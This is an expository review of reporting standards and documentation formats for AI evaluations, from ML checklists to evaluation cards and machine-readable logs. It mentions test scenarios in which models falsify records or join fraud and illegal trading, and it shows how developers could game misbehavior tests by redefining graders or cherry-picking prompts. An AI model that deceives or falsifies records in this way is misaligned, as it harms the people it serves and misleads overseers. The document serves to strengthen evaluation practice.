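Nineteen researchers from computer science, data science, mathematics, the social sciences and biomedicine wrote the REFORMS checklist. They began with the usual steps of a machine learning study and drew on three older checklists: one that NeurIPS used in 2020, one for prediction models in health research, and one for AI in medical imaging. After a virtual discussion and several rounds of feedback, they edited the list together, then each marked items that seemed unclear. Because of the discussion, they also wrote guidelines describing a good answer to each item. The consensus was among these 19 people, so it does not show that researchers in their fields generally agree with the list.

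The checklist has 32 items in eight modules: study goals (3 items), computational reproducibility (5), data quality (7), data preprocessing (3), modeling (6), data leakage (3), metrics and uncertainty (3), and generalizability and limitations (2). Authors note the page or section where they address each item. Three of the modules most directly affect whether an outsider can check a result.

For computational reproducibility, authors provide:

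- the dataset used for training and evaluation, with a link or permanent identifier (2a);
- the exact version of the code, identified in the same way (2b);
- a description of the computing infrastructure (2c);
- a file of instructions for generating the results (2d);
- a script that reproduces every result in the paper (2e).

For metrics and uncertainty, they provide:

- every metric they used, with a reason why the one that selected the final model suits the task (7a);
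- uncertainty estimates, such as confidence intervals, and how they calculated them (7b);
- the reasons for any statistical tests, with a check of the tests' assumptions (7c).

For generalizability, they provide:

- evidence that the findings hold beyond the sample (8a);
- contexts in which they do not expect the findings to hold (8b).

Kapoor and colleagues admit that a script that reproduces everything is hard to provide. They describe two editors who spent 13 months trying to verify the code and data behind 12 papers in a journal's special issue and succeeded with 7.

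### What REFORMS assumes about a study

Several checklist items suit misbehavior tests well. Item 1a requires authors to name the population their claim is about, so a tester would have to say whether a rate describes 30 particular scenarios or office work in general. Item 3e covers the sample size and how often each outcome occurred. Under its guidelines, authors should distinguish the number of individuals from the number of rows in the dataset, since one person may appear in several rows. Similarly, readers of a misbehavior test need separate counts of test items and runs so they can allow for repeated runs.

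But REFORMS is written for studies in which researchers train a predictive model themselves, using part of a dataset, and then test its predictions on the rest against known answers. Most of the modeling and leakage items concern these steps, such as how the researchers divided the data and selected the final model.

Someone testing a language model for misbehavior usually didn't train it and often can't see the data the developer used. The tester also has no list of correct answers, only a grader's opinion of the model's behavior. The tester chooses the prompts, tools, sampling settings and number of attempts, but REFORMS has no item for any of these choices. An author could mention them under the item on evaluation method or in the code, but could also complete the checklist conscientiously without doing so.

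A problem similar to leakage can arise in misbehavior testing, because a model may have learned from published versions of the test scenarios, such as the illegal-trading one. Under REFORMS, authors should justify a claim that the training and test data don't overlap, but an outside tester of a commercial model can rarely do that. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge part of this difficulty. They call large general-purpose models a grey area, note that companies can change their proprietary ones without adequate notice, and leave authors and referees to decide whether the checklist is useful for such models.

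### The first NeurIPS checklist

Pineau and colleagues developed their checklist for papers about machine learning itself. NeurIPS tried it with the final versions of papers from its 2018 conference and made it compulsory in 2019. Authors had to complete it when they submitted a paper, and again if the paper was accepted.

The 2020 version, *The Machine Learning Reproducibility Checklist* (2020), fits on a page. For experimental results, it covers:

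- the hyperparameters (settings that researchers choose, such as how fast a model learns), the range they considered and how they selected the best ones;
- "the exact number of training and evaluation runs";
- a definition of each measure or statistic;
- an average together with a measure of variation, such as error bars;
- the average running time or estimated energy cost;
- the computing infrastructure.

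In its *Reproducibility Checklist* (2021), the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on language research, also asked for the number of runs, but only for results that involve multiple experiments, such as a search for the best hyperparameters.

### The current NeurIPS checklist

In 2021 NeurIPS introduced a broader checklist, which its organizers developed with input from dozens of researchers and from experts in AI ethics. ICML (2024), another large machine learning conference, based its own guidelines on the 2022 version. ACL Rolling Review, which organizes peer review for language research, uses a similar form and describes it as a kind of FAQ that answers reviewers' questions before they ask them.

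The current NeurIPS guidelines have 16 items, three of which concern the experiments most directly. Authors say whether they specified "all the training details (e.g., data splits, hyperparameters, how they were chosen)". They also say whether the paper has error bars "suitably and correctly defined" or other information about statistical significance, and whether it gives "sufficient information on the computer resources" needed to reproduce each experiment. Other items cover matters such as licenses, safeguards and research on human subjects.

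The first item is again worded for authors who trained a model. Under its broader guidance, authors should describe the setting in enough detail for readers to make sense of the results. A tester who follows the guidance will report the temperature and the system prompt, but one who reads only the question might reasonably think neither is a training detail.

The NeurIPS guidance on error bars is more demanding. Authors should explain how they calculated the bars, what assumptions they made, and which source of variation the bars capture. In a misbehavior test, for example, the bars might capture variation from repeated runs alone or from the choice of scenarios too. NeurIPS also warns against symmetric bars that extend to impossible values, such as negative error rates. The textbook method can produce such bars when misbehavior is rare.

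Under the compute item, authors should disclose whether the whole project used more compute than the published experiments, for example on preliminary or failed attempts. This could be very useful in safety testing, because the unpublished attempts in a misbehavior test may include earlier versions of a scenario in which no model misbehaved. Readers could not learn from the total compute how many versions the testers discarded, but they would get some idea of how long the testers had searched.

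### What happens when an author answers no

NeurIPS (2026) asks authors to answer each checklist item with yes, no or N/A and to justify each answer in one or two sentences. Authors who answer yes should also point to the relevant section of the paper. NeurIPS rejects papers without a checklist before review. Reviewers receive the completed checklist and treat it as one factor in their evaluation, and the conference publishes the final version with the paper.

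A "no" is generally not grounds for rejection if the authors justify it. NeurIPS gives the example of error bars that would have taken too much computation. Authors can also decline to release code because it is proprietary. According to the template, however, reviewers will not look kindly on a "no" about whether the abstract and introduction match the results, or about whether the paper discloses what others need to reproduce its main experiments.

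This system is sensible for a conference, which has to choose interesting papers and would lose some of them if it insisted on every detail. Readers also learn from an honest "no" what is missing, but they still don't have the missing number. A paper could report a misbehavior rate of 1%, explain that repeated runs were too expensive, and satisfy NeurIPS, but its readers couldn't tell whether the true rate was below 2%.

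N/A is also ambiguous, because the general instructions define it as either "not applicable" or "not available". In answer to a question about how often the grader was wrong, N/A could mean that the question makes no sense for the study or that nobody measured the error rate. For some items, including the one on error bars, the guidelines limit N/A to papers without experiments.

### Whether the checklists changed practice

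Pineau and colleagues compared NeurIPS before and after the 2019 reforms and found that the share of accepted papers with code available by the deadline for final versions rose from under 50% in 2018 to 74.4% in 2019. Authors from industry often left code out of their first submission, but most reported providing it by the final deadline.

It's hard to say how much of this increase came from the checklist, because NeurIPS introduced two other measures in the same program. It began to expect, but not require, code with accepted papers that presented a new algorithm. It also invited outside teams to try to reproduce accepted papers, and volunteers signed up for 173 of them. There was no comparison group without the checklist. ICML reached 67% in 2019 with a policy of encouraging code, a year before it adapted the checklist, so the code policies may account for much of the increase. Kapoor and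 colleagues note that the NeurIPS increase followed the checklist but do not mention the code policy.

The checklist answers were not always reliable. About 40% of authors reported that they had provided code with their first submission, but reviewers confirmed this for only 71.5% of those papers. Some reviewers may have overlooked the code. Still, code is one of the easiest items to verify, and Pineau and colleagues describe the accuracy of the other answers as an open question.

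When asked, 34% of reviewers said the checklist answers had helped them evaluate a submission. Papers with more "yes" answers on the checklist often had higher acceptance rates, but better papers may be easier to document. Pineau and colleagues report no conclusive evidence that the checklist affected the quality of papers. Kapoor and colleagues support REFORMS with evidence about checklists in other fields, but do not test whether REFORMS itself improves anything.

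The evidence from medicine is somewhat better. Pineau and colleagues cite a 2012 review of CONSORT, the reporting standard for medical trials, which found more complete reporting for 22 checklist items. Complete reporting is closer than available code to what readers of safety tests need. But medical researchers already expected to report uncertainty, and machine learning researchers in 2019 often didn't. In their checklist answers, 87% said they had clearly defined their measures or statistics, while 36% said error bars did not apply to their paper. Only 9% of submissions were primarily about theory, so most of the papers in that 36% probably contained experiments.

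## Cards that describe the evaluation and the evaluator

In 2025 several research groups argued that an evaluation needs its own document, separate from the model card that describes a model and the conference checklist that describes a paper. Developers may run hundreds of tests on one model, and many developers share the same tests, so the details of a test fit awkwardly into any one model's documentation. Other facts that affect a result, such as who paid the testers and how long they had, are not really about the model.

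### EvalCards: a summary of one model's results

Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*, reviewed 68 papers on evaluation reporting and found problems with reproducibility, accessibility and accountability (called governance in an earlier version of the paper). Nobody else can repeat a test when the report leaves out details such as the prompts or the scoring method. Results are less accessible when developers scatter them across papers and blog posts or write them up in language that only specialists understand. Accountability suffers when readers get too little evidence about risks and have no clear way to challenge a claim they think is wrong.

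They argue that existing formats don't solve these problems. The original model card doesn't require each capability to be linked to the benchmark, prompt and metric behind it, and has no dedicated place for safety tests. Benchmark documentation describes a single benchmark well, but someone choosing a model wants to see that model's results on all the benchmarks.

An EvalCard first lists the types of input and output (text, images and so on) and the languages that the developer tested. A table then gives the benchmark, metric and score for each capability. Scores go in either a "zero-shot" column, for prompts without worked examples, or an "alternative prompting" column. A similar table covers safety tests. The card ends with risk assessments by outsiders, giving the evaluator's name and a link to the report, followed by a space for footnotes.

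For GPT-5.5 in the startup fraud scenario, a developer could enter the scenario's name, "share of runs" as the metric, and 65% in the zero-shot column. The card has no field for the temperature, system prompt, scaffold, token limit or number of runs, so a reader would not learn that 65% means 13 runs out of 20. A developer could add these details in the footnotes, and Dhar and colleagues do want the prompts to be available. They also call the format preliminary.

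The team filled in cards for three models from public documents. For OLMo 2, an open model, it found an average safety score of 80.6 across six datasets but no separate scores, so the card could not show whether the model had done badly on one of them. The safety sections for a small Qwen3 model and for Gemini Flash 2.0 are empty because the team found no safety test results in the documents it examined, though the companies may well have run such tests. Google mentioned in its announcement that an internal committee had reviewed Gemini's risks, but it gave no findings.

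The cards' format can also hide missing information. When Dhar and colleagues could not tell how a developer had prompted the model, they put the score under "alternative prompting". An unexplained number in that column can mean either that the developer used some other method or that nobody outside the company knows which method it used. A third column for "unknown" would distinguish these cases.

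The best idea in the proposal may be the procedure for complaints. Developers would link each card to a form for disputing its claims, name the team responsible for replying, and publish deadlines. If a reader recalculates a misbehavior rate and gets a different answer, that reader would have somewhere to send it. (The similarly named Evaluation Cards, from a research group called the EvalEval Coalition, are a separate project that compiles results for thousands of models in a common format, while people fill in EvalCards by hand.)

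### Eval Factsheets: a description of one test

*Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues at Meta, 2025) documents the test rather than the model. They note that two benchmarks may both be meant to measure "reasoning" but do so in incompatible ways, and that benchmark designers often leave their assumptions unstated. Their questionnaire has 27 questions in five sections. The table shows some of the answers for MT-Bench, a conversation test in which one model judges the answers of others.

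| Section | What it covers | Answers for MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Who made the test, and when | UC Berkeley, 2023 |
| Scope | The abilities it measures; inputs and outputs | Following instructions and keeping track of context over several turns; text only |
| Structure | Source, size and organization of the items | 80 questions of two turns each, in eight categories |
| Method | The grader, the procedure and the access required | GPT-4 compares two models' answers; it needs only the outputs |
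| Alignment | Evidence that the test works; known limitations | GPT-4 agrees with human preferences 80% of the time; unsuitable for assessing safety |

Some questions are mandatory and others optional. Bordes and colleagues base the split on the principle that authors must supply what others need to repeat the evaluation, but their paper doesn't list which questions are mandatory.

The factsheet covers much more of the configuration than an EvalCard. Its description of the procedure should include the temperature, top-p and maximum output length. If a model does the grading, the description should also include that model's name, prompt and temperature, and how often it agrees with other graders or with people. The MT-Bench example, which the form's designers completed themselves, omits the grader's prompt and temperature. It also describes MT-Bench both as a set of 80 questions and as a continuously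 updated arena, apparently confusing it with Chatbot Arena, a related project that the example lists separately. Busy developers are likely to make similar mistakes when they fill in the form.

Agreement with human labels is also a poor measure of how well a grader detects rare misbehavior. If a model misbehaves in 1% of runs, a grader that labels every run clean will agree with a careful human 99% of the time but catch no misbehavior. Readers therefore need the true and false positive rates separately.

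The larger limitation is that a factsheet describes how a test is supposed to work, and a developer may run it differently. If a test's factsheet specified a limit of 32,000 tokens and a developer used 10,000 to save money, the measured rate could be very different, and the link to the factsheet would mislead readers about how the developer obtained that rate. The developer would therefore still have to report the settings it used.

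### Audit Cards: who did the testing, and on what terms

Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, argue that even a technically sound evaluation can mislead people who don't know the circumstances behind it, especially since developers have an interest in favorable results. Drawing on 25 earlier papers, they proposed a card with six kinds of information:

- who the auditors are, including their expertise and track record;
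- what they evaluated: the model alone or with its scaffold, its capability or its propensity, and which later changes would make the result obsolete;
- how they evaluated it, and how to interpret the scores;
- what access and resources they had, such as a view of the model's internals, a version without safeguards, computing power, time and money;
- the integrity of the process, meaning how the auditors were chosen and who paid them;
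- whether anyone independent reviewed the work, and how readers can report errors.

Throughout the card, auditors should justify their choices, state their assumptions and admit the limitations.

Access and resources can change what a result means even when the statistics stay the same. If testers see no misbehavior in 300 runs, the upper bound on the rate is about 1% however they prepared. But if they first spent two months trying different prompts and scaffolds, the result suggests that the behavior is hard to bring out. If they had two days and one prompt, the result applies to little beyond that prompt. The testers' identity also matters, because an accountant might recognize a falsified ledger that other people would miss.

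Financial ties matter because many choices in a misbehavior test are defensible. A tester who hopes for more work could favor the developer without falsifying anything, by choosing the more lenient of two reasonable definitions of misbehavior.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on frontier systems, published between 2023 and 2025, on their coverage of each kind of information (0 for none, 1 for minimal, 2 for comprehensive). The reports averaged 1.25 for what the testers evaluated and 1.15 for how they evaluated it, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for integrity. Only 7 of the 20 disclosed anything about access or resources, and none did so comprehensively. Twelve gave some detail about the auditors' expertise, but only three about their background. No report explained what would make its results obsolete. That omission is serious because successive releases of a model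 can behave very differently, as the Claude Opus models did in the fraud scenario.

Only three reports, all from developers, scored above zero for integrity, and they mostly described the terms for people who had provided human comparison data rather than the terms for the auditors. The seven reports from outside testers (Apollo Research, METR and the UK and US government institutes) all scored zero, although a reader of an outside report would want to know about conflicts of interest.

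The scoring was coarse, and it measured how much the reports disclosed, not how good the tests were. A report that admitted having no review process, and explained why, could earn full marks for review. The newest report dates from February 2025, so later ones may do better. Still, four Google DeepMind documents had overall averages from 0.56 to 1.44, and this variation within a single company suggests that the gaps are partly a matter of habit. Regulation gave the company little reason to be consistent. Of the 21 laws, company policies and other frameworks the team examined, 8 called for disclosures about integrity and 2 for disclosures about access and resources.

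Audit Cards don't replace the more technical forms. Staufer and colleagues leave the details of how a test worked to the existing guidance on each type of evaluation, so an auditor could complete the card without mentioning the sampling temperature.

### AEF-1: conditions for outside testers

An Audit Card records the terms that a tester accepted. *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* (AEF-1) sets terms that the tester should insist on. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of organizations that test AI systems.

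One member, SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, helped write AEF-1 and has explained how it applies the standard. SecureBio asks for a version of the model as close as possible to the one that will ship, with the same tools, reasoning settings and safeguards, and another without the safeguards. Its public reports state which configurations it had access to, for how long, and whether that access was enough. They also list the scaffolds, tools and other settings for each test.

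SecureBio accepts funding from companies for some assessments, but never on terms that depend on the results, and it discloses whether it took money. Developers see its reports before publication and can point out confidential business information. Developers can't remove results just for being unfavorable, and if SecureBio redacts anything, it states whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions.

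It reports only summary statistics, so that developers can't train their models to pass particular tasks. This is sensible, but it means a reader couldn't group runs by item to correct a confidence interval. A tester could avoid this problem by publishing the number of items and the within-item correlation without identifying any task.

AEF-1 has attracted criticism over conflicts of interest. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes the Forum's twelve member organizations as closely tied to the AI industry through their staff and funders. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. For example, the company under evaluation could offer the evaluator a job at four times his salary during the evaluation. The paper also argues that an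 evaluator's donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

A few more questions on a disclosure form could easily close most of these gaps. The harder problem, which Bak-Coleman also raises, is that an evaluator may go easy on a company to be invited back. Every outside evaluator has this incentive as long as companies can choose whether to grant access, and disclosing the incentive wouldn't remove it. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) likewise describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between companies and evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators who work inside AI companies to have full editorial control and for a ban on payments that depend on their findings. Those rules would stop a company from buying a result, but it could still invite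 a different evaluator next time.

### PREP-Eval: fixing the plan before the run

Testers normally fill in a card after they have seen the results. Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, complain that Eval Factsheets can therefore "wash questionable practices a posteriori", which gives readers a false sense of quality. They want testers to preregister, that is, to deposit a time-stamped plan before collecting any data, as many medical researchers and psychologists already do. Their protocol has six phases:

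1. Goals and objectives. The testers write down why they are doing the evaluation, what would count as success (including how much uncertainty they will accept), and what resources and risks they expect.
2. Evaluation design. They look at existing methods, choose one and justify it, and specify how they will analyze the data.
3. Project plan. They draft a plan, circulate it for comment and submit it to a time-stamped repository. The plan can be public, or open only to selected reviewers.
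4. Data collection. They run pilots, document any changes these lead to, then run the full test and clean the data.
5. Data analysis. They explore the data, carry out the planned analysis and check its assumptions.
6. Conclusions and review. They draw conclusions, consider what went wrong, decide what to do next and file a final report that explains every departure from the plan.

Suppose a developer has promised that its agent will falsify records in less than 5% of runs. A grader flags 12 of 300 runs. If the runs are independent, the 95% interval reaches 6.9%, so the agent fails. The developer rereads the 12 flagged transcripts and decides that 5 shouldn't count, because the agent told the user what it had done. It rewrites the grader's instructions to match. The count is now 7 in 300, the interval reaches only 4.7%, and the agent passes.

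The new definition might be better than the old one, but the developer looked for mistakes only among the flagged runs, where any correction would lower the rate. The developer didn't reread the other 288 for misbehavior the grader had missed. A factsheet written afterwards could describe the final grader accurately without revealing this. Under PREP-Eval, the original definition would be on file and the developer would have to explain the change, so a careful reader would ask for the counts under both definitions.

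Changing the prompts after seeing the results can be just as misleading. If the true rate is exactly 5%, the model has about a 1.6% chance of passing one test of 300 runs. If the developer tries 20 wordings, all with that same true rate, and reports the best result, the chance of a pass rises to about 28%. The wording may also change the true rate, as it did dramatically in the illegal-trading experiments, so the developer can keep trying wordings until one gives a favorable rate. Reporting only the best of the 20 attempts is selective reporting, and trying different analyses until one gives the desired answer is p-hacking. Preregistration gives readers a much better chance of noticing either one, because they can compare the report with the plan, but it doesn't make them impossible.

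Carro and colleagues argue that testers who preregister can still explore as much as they like if they say which decisions they made after registering. This answers a common objection that preregistration prevents exploration, which would be a problem for misbehavior tests because researchers often have to rewrite a scenario many times before any model misbehaves. Their protocol is also meant to run in cycles, and they suggest separating the tests used during development from those used on the final model. Testers could use one cycle to search for good scenarios, then freeze them, register a new plan and measure how often the model misbehaves.

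Another objection is that the protocol takes too much work at the start. Carro and colleagues answer that testers would have to do much of this work later anyway, and that planning can reveal that a test is too small before anyone runs it. They concede that the protocol is a bad fit for evaluations with very short deadlines. These probably include many tests just before a release, since experts interviewed by Staufer and colleagues described a conflict between thorough testing and commercial pressure to deploy quickly. Carro and colleagues also make an exception for routine evaluations with settled methods. This seems right, because a developer that runs the same published test in the same way on every model has already committed to most of a plan.

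Testers could cheat by running the study first and registering it afterwards. Public registration makes this riskier because reviewers may ask for changes to the plan, which testers can't make once the study is finished. The evidence that preregistration works comes mostly from other sciences, where Carro and colleagues report that it tends to reduce false positives. They demonstrate PREP-Eval on six cases, but five are other researchers' published studies and the sixth is hypothetical, so the cases don't show whether the protocol would have changed anyone's results. They also mention that the UK AI Security Institute already preregisters evaluations and credits the practice with speeding up its work.

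### Duplicated work and unread forms

A developer that adopted all of these proposals would fill in many forms, often with the same information. Bordes and colleagues offer a good way to avoid repeating information about the test itself, which is for its creators to write one factsheet that every model card can link to. Staufer and colleagues don't insist on a separate document and would accept developers adding the missing information to their system cards. They acknowledge that the extra work could still burden small organizations. Dhar and colleagues suggest that software could draft the entries from a model's technical documentation, which the authors would then check.

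Evaluators still need to record the settings for each run. A shared factsheet can't supply them because they can change with every model and test, and people who copy them from logs into a form by hand will make mistakes.

There is little evidence so far that developers want to use these cards. The people proposing EvalCards and Eval Factsheets filled in the completed examples in their papers themselves. AEF-1 has a better record of use. SecureBio follows it for every assessment and has published its own reports on models such as GPT-5.5, but it also helped write AEF-1.

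It is also unclear who would read the cards. The experts Staufer and colleagues interviewed said that other evaluators currently use evaluation reports more than policymakers do, because policymakers lack the time and technical background to read them closely. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet shown their format to be useful. They propose comparing short and detailed versions of a card to see whether readers can find the test conditions and recognize unsupported claims.

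## Machine-readable evaluation records

The software that runs a safety test already has the temperature, the token limit and the transcript of every run, so nobody should have to copy them into a form. The EvalEval Coalition has built two projects on this idea. Every Eval Ever is a common data format for test results, with a public database. Evaluation Cards is a website that displays results from the database and marks missing details.

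The Coalition lets contributors leave many fields blank and hopes that reporting will improve once everyone can see the blanks. In *Evaluation Cards*, Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) argue that forms and checklists make developers repeat work already done for their model and system cards, and that most such proposals came without the software needed to use them at scale. Others want some fields to be compulsory, but a database that rejected incomplete records would exclude almost everything published so far.

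### What a log contains

Inspect, a testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), writes a log of each evaluation. The log's main parts are:

- the setup, including the task, dataset, model, software versions and settings such as temperature;
- the plan, or the sequence of steps for producing an answer;
- the samples, with a transcript and score for each run;
- the overall results from each grader;
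- the time of the evaluation and some summary counts.

Testers can also write down the settings before they start. UK AISI's documentation describes a single file with the complete configuration, including any additional models used in the test. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, has a similar tool called Hawk. According to its manual, *Running Evaluations*, users must declare every model the evaluation may call, including graders, monitors and fallbacks. Fallbacks are easy to forget, but if one handles some of the runs, the misbehavior rate combines results from two models.

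Other testing software arranges the same information differently, and papers usually present results in a form that software can't read. Context left out of a report can matter a great deal. For example, LLaMA 65B has published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the same knowledge test because the testers used different harnesses, the programs that give a model the questions and score its answers. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) counted 31 reporting formats and wrote software that converts logs from Inspect and two other popular harnesses into one format. Volunteers have added converters for many leaderboards.

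### The five parts of a record

An Every Eval Ever record covers one evaluation of one model, and has five blocks of information.

The source block records the organization behind the result, whether the contributor ran the test or copied the score from a paper or leaderboard, and whether the evaluator was the model's developer or an outsider. The model block identifies the model and the service or software that ran it, because the same model can give different results through different providers.

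The configuration block holds the temperature, top-p, token limit, prompt template and similar settings. For agents, it can also hold the available tools, the plan, the limits on the agent's work and the sandbox (the isolated environment where the agent acts). The results block contains the score, the range of possible scores, and whether a lower score is better. It also has fields for a standard error, a confidence interval and the number of samples. If a model did the grading, the record can include that model's name and prompt.

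The last block is an optional file with a line for each attempt at an item. For an agent, the line contains the whole sequence of messages and tool calls, along with the score, token counts and any error. The main record can include the file's length and a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. A reader can use these to detect later tampering.

Contributors must supply the score, the source of the test data and the meaning of the metric. The configuration block is optional, so a record can be valid if it gives a misbehavior rate with no temperature or token limit. Batzner and colleagues made the block optional because stricter rules would exclude most existing results. If a setting is unknown, the record omits it instead of listing a default value.

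The optional file of individual attempts may be the most useful part for safety testing. To show what it can reveal, the team reran three models on fourteen tests and compared each answer's score with the official one. On one reasoning test, the model Pythia had official scores of zero because its recorded answers were blank. In the rerun, it gave real answers and scored slightly above zero. Blank answers would make a model look safer on a misbehavior test, because they contain no misbehavior. On another test, the official run and the rerun had used different items despite following the same procedure, and nobody could have discovered this from the overall scores.

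### A record for a misbehavior test

Suppose a developer tests whether an office agent falsifies records, using 30 items with 10 runs each, and finds 3 cases in 300 runs. A shortened and simplified record might look like this:

```json
{
  "source_metadata": {
    "source_organization_name": "Example AI",
    "evaluator_relationship": "first_party"
  },
  "eval_library": {"name": "inspect_ai", "version": "unknown"},
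  "model_info": {"id": "example-ai/office-agent-2"},
  "evaluation_results": [{
    "evaluation_name": "Record falsification",
    "metric_config": {
      "metric_name": "Misbehavior rate",
      "lower_is_better": true,
      "min_score": 0,
      "max_score": 1
    },
    "score_details": {
      "score": 0.01,
      "uncertainty": {"standard_error": 0.0057, "num_samples": 300}
    },
    "generation_config": {
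      "generation_args": {"temperature": 0.7, "max_tokens": 32000}
    }
  }]
}
```

This record is better than many published results, but several of its fields suit a misbehavior test poorly. The number of samples could mean items or runs, so a reader who sees only "300" can't tell that there were 30 items. The standard error of 0.0057 was calculated as if all 300 runs were independent. If the correlation within items were 0.5, the standard error would be about 0.013. With the file of individual attempts, a reader could group the runs by item and recalculate it.

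Each line of that file contains a judgment of whether the model's answer was correct. An agent that falsifies a ledger hasn't given a wrong answer to a question, so contributors could reasonably fill in this field in opposite ways. Missing scores are more dangerous. The converter for lm-eval-harness enters 0 when it finds no numerical score for an attempt. This is cautious in a knowledge test, because it counts an ungraded answer as wrong, but in a misbehavior test where 0 means "clean", it would count an ungraded run as good behavior.

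The format's main fields also don't include the grader's error rates, whether safeguards were on, or the threshold rule. A developer can put these in a free-form section for additional details. But two developers would probably describe them differently, so software could not compare their records.

The EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary*, from July 2026, lists 79 open comments on the format. One contributor complains that it doesn't distinguish an average over several tests from an ordinary result. A misbehavior rate that pools ten configurations could therefore look the same as a rate for one. Another contributor asks how to record a system that passes work between several models, as many agents now do. The maintainers plan to support such systems in a later version.

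### From literature review to website

Ghosh and colleagues reviewed earlier recommendations to work out what a good report should contain. They preregistered a literature search, found 748 candidate papers and kept 52, all published between 2020 and 2025. Two reviewers extracted and coded 730 recommendations, and agreed closely on how to classify them. The resulting framework has five stages: design, preparation, execution, later use and maintenance, and publication.

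The team also interviewed evaluators, engineers and policy staff in early 2026. (The abstract gives 10 interviews and the main text 12.) Policy staff wanted short, clear conclusions, so the website has a summary view as well as a research view. When settings are missing, the research view lists them, and the summary view shows a plain-English note that nobody has documented how the testers prompted the model.

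The website checks only 28 fields, which cover information likely to appear in published documents. It doesn't check for pilot runs or commitments made before the test, so a complete card doesn't rule out selective reporting.

Every score on the website has a path with up to five levels: family, composite, benchmark, split and metric. For example, the path for a claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH consists of the MATH family, a collection of tests by the company Artificial Analysis, the MATH-500 benchmark, its advanced questions and accuracy. For the startup fraud scenario, a path could end in a metric that counts only changes to records or one that also counts misleading statements to investors, so readers would know that the two rates measure different things. The path doesn't include temperature or scaffold, so readers have to open the individual results to compare configurations.

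The website also has to match different names that sources use for the same model or benchmark. In a check of 200 names of each kind, its matching software was right for 98.3% of models but only 77.4% of benchmarks. An error can make results from two different tests look like conflicting results from one test, or hide that two groups ran the same test.

### The four signals

Evaluation Cards adds four signals to the scores:

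- Reproducibility: whether the record has the minimum settings for a rerun.
- Completeness: how many of the 28 fields have an entry for the benchmark.
- Provenance: whether the developer or an outsider reported the score, and which risks are associated with the benchmark.
- Comparability: whether scores for the same model and metric differ by more than a fixed amount.

The paper's minimum settings are temperature and `max_tokens`, the limit on output length. For agents, they also include the harness, the evaluation plan and the evaluation limits, although one appendix leaves out the harness. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that their list omits random seeds, hardware and whether the model's output is deterministic. The list also omits the system prompt, the tools' names, the safeguards and the grader. Nobody could reproduce the illegal-trading results from these settings, because those results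 depended most on the wording of the messages.

The website has since adopted a longer list. The EvalEval Coalition's *How the four signals are computed* gives eight items: decoding settings, reasoning budget, output length, harness, harness version, context handling (such as how an agent shortens a long history), test set and number of attempts. Some apply only to certain kinds of test.

The longer list is an improvement, but it has two loopholes. A record passes the decoding item if it gives any one of temperature, top-p or top-k, so a developer could pass by reporting only top-p, even though temperature alone made a tenfold difference in the illegal-trading test. The website also skips the agent items when nothing in the record shows that the test involved an agent, so a developer who doesn't mention the scaffold faces fewer checks than one who does.

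Ghosh and colleagues don't attach pass/fail thresholds, letter grades or completeness rankings to the signals. They also don't judge whether a score meets a safety or regulatory limit, because that depends on the use and the jurisdiction. A reader who wants to check a misbehavior rate against a red line must find the limit elsewhere. The team worries that companies will present a high completeness score as proof of a good evaluation, when it shows only that the documentation has few gaps. The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Evaluation Researchers* similarly warns that being able to reproduce a result doesn't mean anyone has done so.

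### What the audit found

Ghosh and colleagues applied their signals to 101,955 reported results (101,843 according to the abstract), covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The results included 50,461 distinct combinations of model, benchmark and metric path. Of these combinations, 96.5% lacked at least one of the minimum settings; 95.6% lacked the token limit and 93.9% lacked the temperature. Every result on an agent benchmark lacked both the plan and the limits.

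These figures measure gaps in the database, which are not always gaps in the original reports. The team collected many results from leaderboards. If a developer gives the temperature in an appendix but the leaderboard copies only the score, the temperature field in the database will be blank. The EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations* treats every absent field as "a claim not made", which is unfair to that developer, although a reader of the database still doesn't have the temperature.

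A few large sources also strongly affect the totals. Batzner and colleagues found that 98% of the rows in their database didn't identify the platform that ran the model. When they weighted the 31 formats equally, the platform was present 27% of the time and the temperature 23%. These figures are still low, but they suggest that some formats preserve much more information than others.

In the audit, 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark had reports from both developers and outsiders. For these pairs, the developers' records contained on average 0.0% of the basic reproducibility settings, compared with 16.6% for the outsiders' records. At least one of these developers has likely published a temperature setting, so the way results enter the database probably explains part of the gap. Some reports may also be mislabeled as coming from developers or outsiders. In July 2026 the Coalition was still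 working on a fix for results from LLM Stats, a site that gathers scores from many places, because its records did not reliably show who had run each test.

The median benchmark had 10.7% of its documentation, equivalent to 3 of 28 fields. This is the least convincing of the headline figures, because most of the fields come from benchmark cards that a language model writes from papers and online repositories, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a card. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, those with a card scored 93% on completeness and the rest 11%, so the median benchmark almost certainly had no card. The 10.7% figure therefore reflects how many cards the software had produced more than how well researchers document their tests.

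The evidence that results are rarely checked independently is stronger. Of the 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark, 98.2% had results from only one party. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organizations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% of the metric's range. For example, GPT-5's score on MATH-500 ranged from 84.7% to 98.9% across three organizations. Because such disagreements are common, it is risky to trust a score that nobody else has tried to reproduce.

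### The 5% flag and rare misbehavior

The comparability signal flags a result if the highest and lowest reported scores differ by more than 5% of the metric's full range. A misbehavior rate can range from 0% to 100%, so a result is flagged only when the highest and lowest rates are more than 5 percentage points apart.

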